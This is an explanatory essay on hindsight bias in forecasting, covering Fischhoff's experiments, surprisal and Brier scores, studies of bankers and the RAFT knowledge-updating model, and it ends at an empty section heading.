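# Hindsight bias and learning from forecasting surprises

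## What hindsight bias is and what a surprise should teach a forecaster

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was or how strongly they had expected it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, sometimes calling it the "knew-it-all-along effect". Forecasters improve partly by noticing which of their forecasts went wrong, and hindsight bias may prevent this by making them remember a bad forecast as a good one.

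In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a group of experts to estimate the probability that the Soviet Communist Party would lose its monopoly on power within five years. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and in 1992 and 1993 Tetlock reminded the experts of the question and asked what they had said. On average they recalled a number 31 percentage points too high. One expert who had said 20% remembered saying 70%. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"* quotes this story from *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner.

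It would be odd if the experts had learned nothing from 1991, and knowing more afterwards is not an error in itself. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) argue that whether it is an error to use later knowledge depends on which moment a person is judging. In their example, a doctor should use a recent X-ray that clearly shows a tumor to treat the patient now. But the doctor would be wrong to testify that a colleague should have seen the tumor on an earlier X-ray that looked fine to the unaided eye.

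### Measuring the bias

Researchers measure hindsight bias by comparing groups or by testing memory. In a group comparison, a foresight group judges a case without knowing how it ended, and a hindsight group judges the same case after learning the ending. The bias is the gap between their average estimates.

The classic example of hindsight bias comes from Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), in which students in Jerusalem read about 150 words on the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. According to the passage, the Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they were fighting on ground that suited them, and the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. The students then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to four possible outcomes. Twenty students in the foresight group, who were not told the outcome, gave a British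 victory an average probability of 33.8%. Another twenty, whose passage ended with a sentence reporting a British victory, gave it 57.2%.

Fischhoff gave other groups false endings, which had the same effect. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students who were told no outcome. He ran 24 such comparisons over four stories, and students rated the reported outcome as more likely every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The famous figure for the British victory is not typical, because that increase was the largest of the 24.

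These students may not have made a mistake, because the question asked for probabilities in the light of the passage, which included the ending, and an ending is evidence. Fischhoff imagined a judge who has seen four such wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. On hearing that they have won a fifth, the judge can properly raise the estimate above 50% (to 60%, on a simple count). So in a second experiment he asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Across the four stories the gap was still 9.2 points, which is better evidence of a bias than the first experiment. For the British victory, though, students trying to ignore the outcome gave it 29.8%, and students who had not been told the outcome gave it 29.4%. Fischhoff could find no reason for the weaker Gurkha results except sampling error.

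The wording of the task may matter more than Fischhoff allowed. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), people who knew the outcome put its likelihood at 59% under hindsight instructions, then at 49% when the instructions switched to foresight. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study have also had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a gap of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no reliable difference; pooling every comparison gave a gap of only 0.12 standard deviations. Short, neutral stories about distant strangers seem to be a less reliable test of the bias than their fame suggests. But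 Roese and Vohs knew of more than 800 papers on the bias, on subjects from medical diagnosis to labor disputes, so the research does not rest on these stories alone.

The memory test requires only one group of people, who write down a forecast, learn the outcome, and then try to recall what they wrote. Tetlock's Soviet question worked this way, as did an early study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth of forecasts about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, give an everyday example. Someone guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and later recalls having guessed 80. To separate this bias from ordinary forgetting, researchers include questions whose answers they withhold. On those questions, people who forget their guess recall a number closer to the right answer about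 as often as one farther from it.

When the original number was written down, there is little doubt about whether a person has misremembered it. But someone who remembers the number correctly can still feel that the outcome was bound to happen, and a comparison of groups may detect that feeling.

In reversed hindsight bias, people judge an outcome less predictable after it happened than they or others did before. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Yopchick and Kim in which participants read that one army was better disciplined but the other had won. Participants thought an uninformed reader would have expected the better-disciplined army to win.

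### Surprise as a feeling and as a number

Surprise in the everyday sense is a feeling that an outcome was unexpected or is hard to explain. *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013) reports wide agreement that it is an emotion that arises when events do not match a person's expectations. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people how surprised they are. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) had people guess strangers' weights from photographs, showed them the true weights and asked them to rate their surprise from 0 to 100. On their account, the function of surprise is to mark a prediction as wrong and direct attention to whatever contradicted it.

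Surprisal is a quantity from information theory. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to the thing that then happened, its surprisal in bits is

surprisal = −log₂(*p*)

An outcome that had a 50% chance carries 1 bit of surprise, one at 20% carries about 2.3 bits, and one at 1% carries about 6.6. Halving the probability adds one bit, and an outcome the forecaster thought certain carries none.

How surprised people feel often doesn't match an outcome's surprisal. If someone draws ball 417 from an urn of a thousand numbered balls, the surprisal is about 10 bits, but nobody is startled. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that when all outcomes are equally improbable, they all score as surprising, though people neither find them surprising nor learn anything from them. One alternative measure subtracts the surprisal of the most likely outcome, which gives ball 417 a score of zero.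 *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions and reports no consensus on which is right.

Unlike the feeling of surprise, surprisal depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so hindsight bias can't change it once both are recorded. The Soviet expert's forecast had a surprisal of 2.3 bits in 1991 and still does. A 70% forecast would have had a surprisal of about half a bit. Someone who now misremembers the forecast as 70% misses most of the surprise, and may well no longer feel it either.

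### Scoring a forecaster

A single surprise is weak evidence that a forecaster is bad. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and the Soviet collapse may have been one of those times. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts and a measure of calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match what happens. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% will happen. If such a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, four or more will happen only about once in eighty tries, so a forecaster who sees four happen has good reason to suspect that 10% was too low.

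*Expert Political Judgment*, an account of Tetlock's research on experts, separates calibration from discrimination. Discrimination is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to those that don't. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Moore and Schatz study a calibration failure called overprecision, which is being surer that one's belief is accurate than the record justifies.

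The Brier score combines these qualities in one figure. It is the average squared gap between each probability and its outcome, where the outcome *o* counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The Soviet expert's 20% scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, which is much worse, while the remembered 70% would score 0.09, which is much better. The Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament team that Tetlock helped to lead, used Brier scores to find out which people were accurate and which habits went with accuracy (AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). The people it selected for unusually accurate records are known as superforecasters.

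This arithmetic requires the original number. A registered forecast is a dated, written prediction that states a probability or a range, together with a rule for deciding whether it came true. The number matters as much as the date, because a forecaster who gave only a vague phrase could claim to have been right whatever happened, and could sincerely believe it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia. When their chief, Sherman Kent, asked his team what odds they had meant, one analyst said about 80% and another about 20%, according to the version of the story reproduced on Slate Star Codex. In *Hindsight* (1974), Fischhoff was already advising forecasters to write down their predictions and their reasons.

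### Two lessons in one outcome

That 1974 paper opens with a prison escape. Carl Cletus Bowles, a murderer serving a life sentence in Oregon, had been a model prisoner, and the penitentiary let him out on an overnight pass. He fled, and later kidnapped and probably murdered a couple. Looking back at his record, the local newspaper decided it showed he could not be trusted. Fischhoff thought this reduced the warden's lesson to "don't issue passes to prisoners you can see are going to escape", which would help nobody with the next prisoner. He thought the case showed instead that nobody can predict very well what prisoners will do on a pass, and that a prison which grants passes has to plan for that uncertainty, for example by screening prisoners statistically or telling the public about the risk.

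The newspaper's conclusion is an example of learning the answer, which means learning the fact that an outcome reveals, along with related facts about the world. Here the fact is what sort of man Bowles was. Fischhoff's alternative is calibration learning, which means using past errors to correct one's confidence in later forecasts. Modirshanechi and colleagues consider a similar choice with lower stakes. Someone who has read a forecast of sun opens the curtains and sees a street full of snow. Is that person surprised because the expectation was wrong, or because the weather forecast now deserves less trust?

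Understanding a surprise and becoming better calibrated can happen separately. After 1991, a Soviet expert could have read every memoir of the collapse, understood it thoroughly, and still called the next regime's survival 95% certain on evidence no better than before. Or the expert could have learned almost nothing new about the Soviet Union but found, in a file of old forecasts, that events given a 20% chance had happened half the time. An expert who had learned this would make better forecasts about China or Iran than one who had only read the memoirs, at least in the sense of being badly wrong less often.

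Researchers disagree about which of these kinds of learning hindsight bias harms, if either. It might harm only calibration learning, so that people absorb the facts of each surprise but stay as sure of themselves as before. It might harm the learning of answers, if someone who "knew it all along" sees no reason to ask why the event happened. It might harm both, or it might harm neither, if people misremember their old forecast but this doesn't affect their next one. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on his 1975 paper, Fischhoff treats the failure to see how much one had to learn as a form of overconfidence. Others think the bias is how successful learning feels to the learner.

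The standard experiments show how people misjudge the past. They cannot settle how hindsight bias affects learning, because they don't measure what the same people forecast next and how sure they are of it. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) noted in *Hindsight Bias* that, after three decades of work on the bias, surprisingly little research bore directly on how it relates to learning from experience.

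## The argument that hindsight bias prevents learning

In a few papers from 1974 and 1975, Fischhoff both measured hindsight bias and argued that it stops people from learning. He started from a claim about how people make sense of an event and concluded that they will forecast the next one badly. His experiments support the first claim much better than this conclusion.

The argument starts from Fischhoff's proposal that people who learn an outcome immediately fit it into everything else they know about the case, which changes what some of the facts mean to them. His students rated how much each fact in the Gurkha passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. Those who read that the British had won gave an average rating of 5.8 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The average was 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won, and 4.3 among those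 who read no ending. Presumably readers see the reverses as a useful lesson if the British went on to win, and as ordinary bad news if they didn't.

Students also cited facts and reasons that fitted any outcome. They thought it important that the British governor-general had decided to deal with the Gurkhas "once and for all", whichever side they believed had won. Fischhoff found that they also cited the American experience in Vietnam in support of every outcome. One student, who had read that the Gurkhas won, defended her high estimate by pointing out that the British had also lost the War of 1812. (Fischhoff objected that the British had burned much of Washington and broken off that war only because of events in Europe.) A reason that would have explained the opposite result equally well was not a good reason to expect the reported one. Fischhoff's *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*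 illustrates the same problem with two charts from a handbook for stock pickers. One shows a price meeting "resistance" and the other a price finding "support", but the two patterns are essentially identical until the sudden move at the end of each chart.

The next step in the argument is that people don't notice this happening. They make sense of an event so naturally that they may not realize that knowing the ending helped them do it. Fischhoff's students mostly failed when they tried to answer as if they had not read the ending. Students did little better in a third experiment, in which 94 of them guessed how students elsewhere, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. For 14 of the 16 endings, students who had read the ending gave higher guesses of how likely the others had rated it than students who had read no ending. The average gap was 8.7 percentage points.

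Fischhoff called this unnoticed drift "creeping determinism", to distinguish it from the philosophical belief that whatever happens has to happen. Someone with that philosophical belief can think Bowles was always going to escape from his overnight pass, yet still be astonished that he did and try to find out why. A creeping determinist thinks there is nothing to investigate, because anyone could have seen the escape coming.

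People interpret events using general rules, such as that a model prisoner can be trusted with a night out, and each new event tests those rules. If people underestimate how often the past surprised them, Fischhoff wrote, they are putting their rules to "inordinately weak tests" and will presumably find little reason to change them. He wrote in 1974 that "a surprise-free past may well portend a surprise-full future," because people go on to make their next forecast from the same faulty rules.

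Institutions can go wrong in the same way. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy relieved Admiral Kimmel of command and lowered his rank. If Kimmel could have seen the attack coming, the lesson is to find better admirals. If it was obvious only afterwards, Fischhoff argued, the lesson is to spend more on preventing surprises or preparing for them. Hindsight makes people more likely to draw the first lesson, and the replacement's main advantage may be that he did not make this particular mistake.

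On this account, people learn the answer almost too well but have trouble learning how confident to be in their predictions. They know that Bowles escaped and can explain it fluently, but they are as sure as ever about the next prisoner. Fischhoff sometimes went further, suggesting that knowing the outcome may keep people from learning anything from the past. He doubted that genuine learning explained most of the shift in his students' estimates, but he based this doubt on remarks by historians and other observers, not on an experiment.

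### The Nixon trips

The students in the Gurkha experiments had never made a forecast, so those experiments could not test whether people misremember their forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, collected real forecasts before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Students at two Israeli universities gave a probability to each of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip. For the China trip, these included Nixon meeting Mao at least once. For the Soviet trip, they included the police arresting a group of Jews who tried to speak to Nixon, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space program.

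Between two weeks and several months after the trip, the researchers asked the same students, without warning, to fill in the questionnaire again with the numbers they had given the first time. If they had forgotten a number, they were to give the one they would have chosen just before the trip. They then marked whether they thought each event had happened. This was useful because the students often disagreed with one another and with newspaper reports.

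For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given. The proportion was 67% among those who answered after two weeks and 84% among those who waited three to six months, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The bias was weak for events they believed had not happened. Only 57% tended to remember lower probabilities than they had given, which could easily be chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that events make less of an impression when they don't happen. They added that people had noticed how little these trips produced and may have remembered being surprised by it.

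The study also shows that the students' memory errors almost completely hid a real fault in their forecasts. Their original forecasts were fairly well calibrated, except for the events they thought least likely. Of the events they had given no chance, 10% happened, as far as the students knew, and so did 16% of those they had put at 5%. They could have corrected this by being slower to call things impossible. But in the forecasts they remembered making, very few of the events they had put below 30% happened.

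Students still remembered giving high probabilities to events that then failed to occur, so a student looking back would have had some reason to distrust a forecast of 95%. They were much less likely to remember giving low probabilities to events that did occur.

Fischhoff and Beyth described how such an error could affect the next decision. Someone gives an event a 30% chance, is unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having said 50%. This person concludes that they more or less saw it coming and that their only mistake was not acting, so they resolve to be ready the next time something looks 50% likely. But the next such event will look 30% likely, as the last one did, and they will be unprepared again. Had they remembered the 30%, they might have learned that their information was poor and that they should expect many surprises.

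This was a hypothetical case, and Fischhoff and Beyth conceded that they had not shown that distorted memories cause worse forecasts. The whole argument depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that learning from experience has to be at least partly conscious. If people can adjust their view of the world without recalling what they used to think, a false memory of the old forecast may do no harm. Fischhoff and Beyth considered this possibility and thought it usually wrong.

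### Two worked examples

Some arithmetic shows how much damage the bias could do if the assumption holds. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of twenty unrelated events, and six of them happen. A well-calibrated forecaster would see six or more only about once in ninety such sets, so this one was almost certainly too sure that the events would not occur. The Brier score is

(6 × 0.9² + 14 × 0.1²) / 20 = 0.25

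which is no better than answering 50% to everything. Now suppose the forecaster remembers having put the six events that happened at 40%, and remembers the other fourteen correctly. The score becomes

(6 × 0.6² + 14 × 0.1²) / 20 = 0.115

| | Real forecasts | Remembered forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Events at 10% | 20, of which 6 happened | 14, of which none happened |
| Events at 40% | None | 6, all of which happened |
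| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.115 |
| Apparent fault | Overconfident | Underconfident |

The reversal in the last row matters more than the improved score. In the real record, events given a 10% chance happened 30% of the time, so the forecaster should raise such estimates. In the remembered record, every event at 40% happened and none at 10% did, which suggests that the forecaster was too timid and should move estimates closer to 0% and 100%. If the next twenty events are of the same kind, a forecaster who has learned to answer 30% instead of 10% can expect a score of 0.21. One who has learned to answer 2% can expect about 0.29, which is worse than before.

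The 40% figure is only an assumption about how far memory drifts. In the experiments on short stories, the average shift was about ten points, which would turn 10% into 20% and give a remembered score of 0.199. The Nixon study suggests larger errors. For events that students believed had happened, Fischhoff and Beyth's fitted line implies that students would remember a 10% forecast as about 58%, although some of the data points behind the line rest on five judgments or fewer.

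The bias can also distort a choice between two views of the world. Suppose someone holds a "slow progress" view of some technology, according to which a certain advance had a 10% chance of arriving this year. A rival "fast progress" view gave it 60%. The person starts out 80% confident in the slow view and 20% in the fast one, and then the advance arrives. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fast view should become

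(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.60

The fast view made the outcome six times as likely as the slow view did, and that is enough to make it the favorite. But suppose the person now remembers the slow view as having given the advance 40%. Then the calculation is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27

The outcome now seems only one and a half times as likely under the fast view as under the slow view, so it is only weak evidence against the slow view. Even if memory also inflates the fast view's forecast from 60% to 80%, the probability that the fast view is right rises only to 33%.

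These errors compound. After three independent surprises of this size, someone using the original numbers would be 98% sure of the fast view, while someone who turned every 10% into 40% would be 46% sure of it and still think the slow view slightly more likely.

The example assumes that people weigh the two views after their memory of the forecast has changed. Someone who did the calculation on the day the news broke, using the original 10%, would reach 60%, and misremembering the 10% later would do no harm. It is hard to say how often people do the calculation that early. Most never write down what their general outlook implies about next year, and they tend to ask what the slow view "really" predicted only after the advance has happened.

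### How surprising research results seem

Critics often tell scientists that a study wasted money because everybody knew what it would find. Slovic and Fischhoff suspected that some of these critics had not actually known the result beforehand. In *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), they tested whether knowing a result makes it seem less surprising and more certain to replicate.

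Munnich and Ranney (2019), in *Learning From Surprise*, describe one of the experiments. The hindsight group read the introduction, method and results of six research papers. For each paper, they rated how surprising the result was and how likely it was to be repeated if the study were run again. The foresight group read only the introduction and method, and made the same ratings for two possible results. For five of the six papers, the foresight group gave reliably higher surprise ratings to the result that the hindsight group had read. They also rated that result less likely to be repeated for five of the six papers, though not the same five.

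The second finding is more useful here because it concerns a forecast. A published result is a good reason to expect the same result next time, so some confidence was justified. But the foresight group, who imagined the same result and judged what would follow, were less confident that it would recur. The people who knew the result therefore seem to have been surer about the next study than they would have been if asked beforehand.

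Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) replicated this part of the work in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeating the first of the 1977 experiments with 608 participants. They found hindsight bias in judgments about the future, with an average gap of 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

The evidence on surprise itself is less secure. In the 1977 experiment, one group reported how surprised they were, while the other had to guess how surprised they would be, and people may overestimate their future surprise. Another experiment that Munnich and Ranney describe avoids this problem because everyone rated their surprise after seeing the true figure. American traffic deaths per head fell by 27% between 2005 and 2010, but when researchers asked an online sample of Americans to estimate the 2010 figure, 79% thought the rate had risen. On seeing the true number,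 the typical person in this group was "very surprised". A second group saw the number without estimating it first and was typically only "slightly surprised".

Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, found little evidence that knowing a result makes it seem less surprising. They gave short news-style accounts of four studies to 112 online workers and then to 166 psychology students. Among the workers, those who did not know the results gave the highest average surprise ratings for all four studies, but the difference was reliable for only one. The students' ratings showed no reliable differences. The researchers had asked everyone to explain how the study could have come out differently before giving a rating, and they suspected that this had removed hindsight bias.

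Fischhoff's argument also depends on surprise being useful when people do feel it, and there is some evidence that it is. In a study that Munnich and Ranney describe, 95 eighth-grade students estimated statistics on subjects such as immigration and athletes' pay, then saw the true figures and rated their surprise. The more a figure had surprised them, the more accurately they recalled it eight days later, but surprise did not predict recall after twelve weeks. Students who remembered a surprising figure had learned the answer, though a student who was badly wrong about athletes' pay may not have become any less sure of the next guess.

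### Bankers and the size of the next shock

If hindsight bias makes past errors look small, people should expect small errors in the future. Bruno Biais and Martin Weber formally modeled this idea in *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance* (2009). The people in their model cannot remember how little they knew before receiving new information, so when they try to learn an asset's volatility, they underestimate how widely its returns swing.

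A simplified version of the reasoning shows why. An investor judges volatility partly from how far past returns fell from what they had expected. Hindsight bias pulls the remembered expectation toward the result, by some fraction *b*:

remembered expectation = (1 − *b*) × original expectation + *b* × result

The remembered error is therefore (1 − *b*) times the real one. Suppose an investor expected a fund to gain 5% in a year, and it lost 15%. The error was 20 percentage points. If *b* is 0.3, the investor remembers having expected a loss of 1%, so the remembered error is 14 points. The remembered error shrinks in the same proportion when the fund does better than expected, so the distortions don't cancel out, and the investor's estimate of volatility stays 30% too low however many years of returns they study.

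This makes the biggest difference for rare events. Suppose the fund's yearly returns follow a bell curve with a true standard deviation of 20 points, and the investor believes it is 14. The return will miss expectations by 40 points or more, in either direction, about once in 22 years, but the investor expects such a miss about once in 230 years. Underestimating the spread in this way is a form of overprecision, so Fischhoff's argument predicts that people with more hindsight bias should give ranges that are too narrow.

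Biais and Weber tested the idea on 66 students at Mannheim University and found that hindsight bias reduced their estimates of volatility. This is close to a test of the argument, because an estimate of volatility describes how wrong one's next forecast is likely to be.

In Biais and Weber's second experiment, with 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, the more biased bankers performed worse. O'Reilly's *The Indomitable Investor* reports that the bankers who made the most money had the least bias. It quotes Biais and Weber, who argue that biased traders fail to recognize that their view of the market was wrong, so they hold losing positions too long.

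The banker result shows that hindsight bias occurs among professionals with money at stake, and that the more biased bankers tend to do their jobs less well. This counts against the idea that the bias is limited to students reading about events in Nepal. Biais and Weber also report that their findings hold after controlling for location, information, overconfidence and experience, which makes some rival explanations less likely, such as that novices are both more biased and less successful.

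But a correlation cannot show that the bias caused the poor performance. Poor performance could instead increase the bias. Munnich and Ranney list the wish to avoid blame among the sources of hindsight bias, and a banker who has had a bad year has more blame to avoid. Some third quality could also affect both. Bankers with better memories, or more skill with numbers, might recall their estimates more accurately and also make better trades. Even if the bias does lower performance, the correlation does not show how. Bankers might misjudge volatility, as the model implies, hold on to losing positions, or waste time blaming colleagues for failing to foresee events that no one could have foreseen. A stronger test would reduce the bias in randomly chosen traders and then compare their later results with those of the rest.

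## The argument that hindsight bias is a sign of learning

Fischhoff thought that people who misremember their forecasts fail to learn from them. In *Hindsight Bias: A By-Product of Knowledge Updating?*, Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000) proposed almost the reverse, that people misremember their forecasts because they have learned. Learning an outcome adds to what people know about a subject. When they can't recall an old judgment, they reconstruct it from what they know now, and the new knowledge pulls the answer toward the outcome.

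### How new knowledge changes an old answer

Their model, called RAFT, covers choices between two options, such as which of two candidates will win an election. It assumes that people use a simple rule called "take the best". They rank the available clues, or cues, by how reliable each seems. Then they go down the list until a cue favors one option, choose that option, and ignore the remaining cues.

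In *Hindsight bias*, Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) illustrate the model with two German colleagues who bet on the 2000 American presidential election. Peter picked Al Gore and Michael picked George W. Bush. Suppose Peter relied on four cues, with economic prosperity at the top. He didn't know which candidate prosperity favored, so he moved on to charisma. He had heard that Gore lacked charisma but didn't know whether Bush had it. Neither man was a sitting president seeking re-election, so that cue didn't help either. The last cue, which party held the White House, favored Gore, so Peter chose him.

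| Cue, in Peter's order | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| Economic prosperity | Unknown for both | Unknown for both |
| Charisma | Gore lacks it, Bush unknown | Gore lacks it, Bush has it |
| Seeking re-election | Neither | Neither |
| Party in power | Gore's | Gore's |
| Deciding cue | Party in power | Charisma |
| Peter's answer | Gore | Bush |

Then Bush wins. If charisma helps candidates win, a win is some evidence of charisma, so Peter, who had not known which candidate was more charismatic, comes to assume it was Bush. By the time Michael reminds him of the bet, Peter has forgotten which side he took. He goes down the same list, stops at charisma, and sincerely remembers having picked Bush. Because he had already forgotten his choice, the result changed only one of the facts he used to reconstruct it.

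The model does not predict hindsight bias every time. Learning the outcome fills only some of the gaps in people's knowledge of the cues, and their beliefs about the cues also change at random. The rebuilt answer therefore sometimes matches the original and sometimes moves away from the outcome, which is called reversed hindsight bias.

Hoffrage and his colleagues tested the model in two studies. In one, participants played an employee of a health insurer and learned facts about a dozen fictional applicants, such as whether they smoked, were overweight or had parents with hypertension. The researchers told them how reliably each fact pointed to the applicant with higher blood pressure (80% of the time for parents' hypertension, 60% for smoking). Participants then judged which of two applicants had higher blood pressure and reported what they remembered of each one's risk factors. In a later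 session, some of them learned the correct answers before trying to recall their original choices.

In both studies, learning the correct answer shifted people's beliefs about the cues toward that answer more often than away from it, while the beliefs of people who got no feedback shifted equally often in both directions. For example, someone who learned that one applicant had the higher blood pressure might then remember that applicant as a smoker.

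The model accounted for about 75% of the cases in which people showed hindsight bias or its reverse. Hertwig and colleagues report that its predictions matched people's recollections 83.5% of the time in one study and 69.5% in the other. Guessing would also get a fair number right, because a recalled choice can only move toward the correct answer, move away from it or stay the same. A better reason to believe the model is that Hoffrage and colleagues reduced the bias by helping people retrieve what they had known before the feedback. It is hard to see why this would help if the outcome had directly damaged the memory of the choice.

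In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people lowered their estimates after a switch to foresight instructions, which fits the model less well. They could not have done this if the ending had simply replaced what they knew before. But they were estimating the probability of an outcome, not reconstructing a forgotten choice, so the result limits the model's scope more than it contradicts the model.

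### What people gain from updating

The same process that misleads Peter about his bet could help him with other questions. Hertwig and colleagues simulated people who had to say which of two German cities was larger, using cues such as whether a city was a state capital or had a major-league soccer team. Each simulated person answered 41 questions, learned the correct answers and used them to fill in some missing facts. When they answered the same questions again, their average accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.8%. They also improved on the full set of 3,321 possible pairs of cities, although they had received no feedback on about 99% of them.

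Fischhoff worried that outcome knowledge may keep people from learning anything from the past. Hertwig and colleagues replied that the bias itself "suggests that we learn from the past". They argued that remembering every old judgment would interfere with the information people need now, so it may be worth losing some accuracy about the past to make better inferences later.

The simulation shows that updating can help, but not how much it helps real people, who sometimes fill the gaps with errors. When Hertwig and colleagues went back to one of the studies from 2000, they found that two-thirds of the updated information was correct. They illustrate how updating can go wrong with a voter who didn't know the heights of the candidates in the 2000 election. The taller candidate had won nearly every presidential race since the Second World War, so after Bush won, the voter might conclude that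 he was taller than Gore, when in fact Gore was taller.

If hindsight bias comes from filling gaps in knowledge, people who know less should show more of it. Simulated people who knew 30% of the facts about the cities showed about seven times as much bias as those who knew 90%. In the insurance study, human participants who received feedback also tended to show less bias the more they knew, though the correlation was weak (−0.15).

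But the size of someone's bias is a poor guide to how much they have learned. Simulated people with many false beliefs about the cities showed less bias than those with few, partly because they often answered from a false belief before reaching a gap in their knowledge that feedback could fill. A person who shows little hindsight bias may know the subject well or be badly misinformed about it.

*Does Hindsight Bias Impair Learning?* (Quinn, Pezzo and Foster, 2018) cites an earlier study by Pezzo and Quinn in which people who showed more hindsight bias tended to learn less. Quinn, Pezzo and Foster designed a harder version of its task, in which people learned to recognize the work of three impressionist painters, partly to find out whether working memory explained the association. People with less working memory capacity might both learn more slowly and lose track of their old answers. The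 association could also fit RAFT, since slow learners have more gaps for feedback to fill. Still, it means that hindsight bias can be a by-product of learning without being a sign that someone learns well.

### Learning from other countries

RAFT's evidence for better answers to new questions came from a computer. Gross, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, looked for the same benefit in people. They drew on research into "seeding", in which learning a few true figures makes people better at estimating others of the same kind. Someone who learns that Spain has 48 million inhabitants will probably estimate Spain's population better next time, and may also do better on France or Canada because they now know roughly how large countries' populations are.

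Gross and colleagues noticed that the standard memory test of hindsight bias already contains a seeding experiment, because people see true figures before they try to recall their estimates. They only had to add a final round of new estimates. Kreis (2025), a co-author, describes both experiments in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*. In the first, people who had seen the true populations of some countries recalled their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. They also gave better new estimates, both for those countries and for countries whose populations they had not seen.

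The two effects might still have had separate causes. One rival explanation is anchoring, in which a recently seen number pulls a later estimate toward it, even if the number is irrelevant. The second experiment therefore divided people into four groups after their first estimates. One group saw the true populations of the countries they had estimated, and another saw the populations of different countries. A third saw the true figures for the countries they had estimated, but labeled as something unrelated, such as movie budgets. The fourth saw no figures.

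People who saw only the populations of other countries still showed hindsight bias, though nobody had told them the answers to the questions they were recalling. They also got better at estimating the populations of new countries. People who saw the right numbers with the wrong labels showed neither effect, which counts against simple anchoring. If the numbers distorted memory only when people could use them as knowledge, the distortion probably came from using them that way.

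In 2021, Kreis, Pachur and Gross presented a country-population experiment with 292 participants in *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*. It had the same four groups and produced the same pattern. The design matches that of the 2023 paper's second experiment, which had 295 participants, so this is probably an early report of the same work and not a separate confirmation. It does explain how the researchers measured error, which was by the gap between the base-10 logarithms of the estimate and the true figure:

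error = |log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(true figure)|

In their example, someone estimates 35 million for a country of 47 million, an error of 0.128. The person later recalls having said 39 million, which would have been an error of 0.081. The bias is the difference, 0.047.

Kreis, Pachur and Gross conceded that a subtler form of anchoring was still possible, because someone trying to recall an estimate for one country might have started from the figure for a similar country. They planned to test this with relevant information that contained no numbers.

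Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) separately confirmed the result in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, which repeated the experiment with food. Three hundred people estimated the grams of sugar in items such as a kiwi, and the misleading labels now presented the sugar figures as longitudes of European cities. The average error changed as follows:

| What people saw | Recalled estimates | Estimates for new foods |
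|---|---|---|
| True figures for the same foods | 2.9 g smaller | 6.6 g smaller |
| True figures for other foods | 2.3 g smaller | 3.7 g smaller |
| The same numbers as longitudes | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| An unrelated text | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The improvement on new foods was larger than the hindsight bias, as it had been for new countries. If people rebuilt their old estimates entirely from updated knowledge, the two changes should have been about the same size. Kreis concludes that something else must also affect recall, perhaps people's sense of how accurate they had been. People who saw true figures for the same foods also recalled about 35% of their original estimates exactly, and the researchers left those out of the comparison.

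These experiments are good evidence that updating causes at least part of the bias in estimates of quantities, but they are weaker evidence about forecasts of single events. Anyone who moves their estimate toward the true sugar content of a kiwi becomes more accurate, but an election result is only one of the results that could have occurred. If Peter had given Bush a 45% chance, Bush's win would not show that 45% was too low, and the charisma Peter then credited to Bush might be imaginary.

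### How much the bias matters

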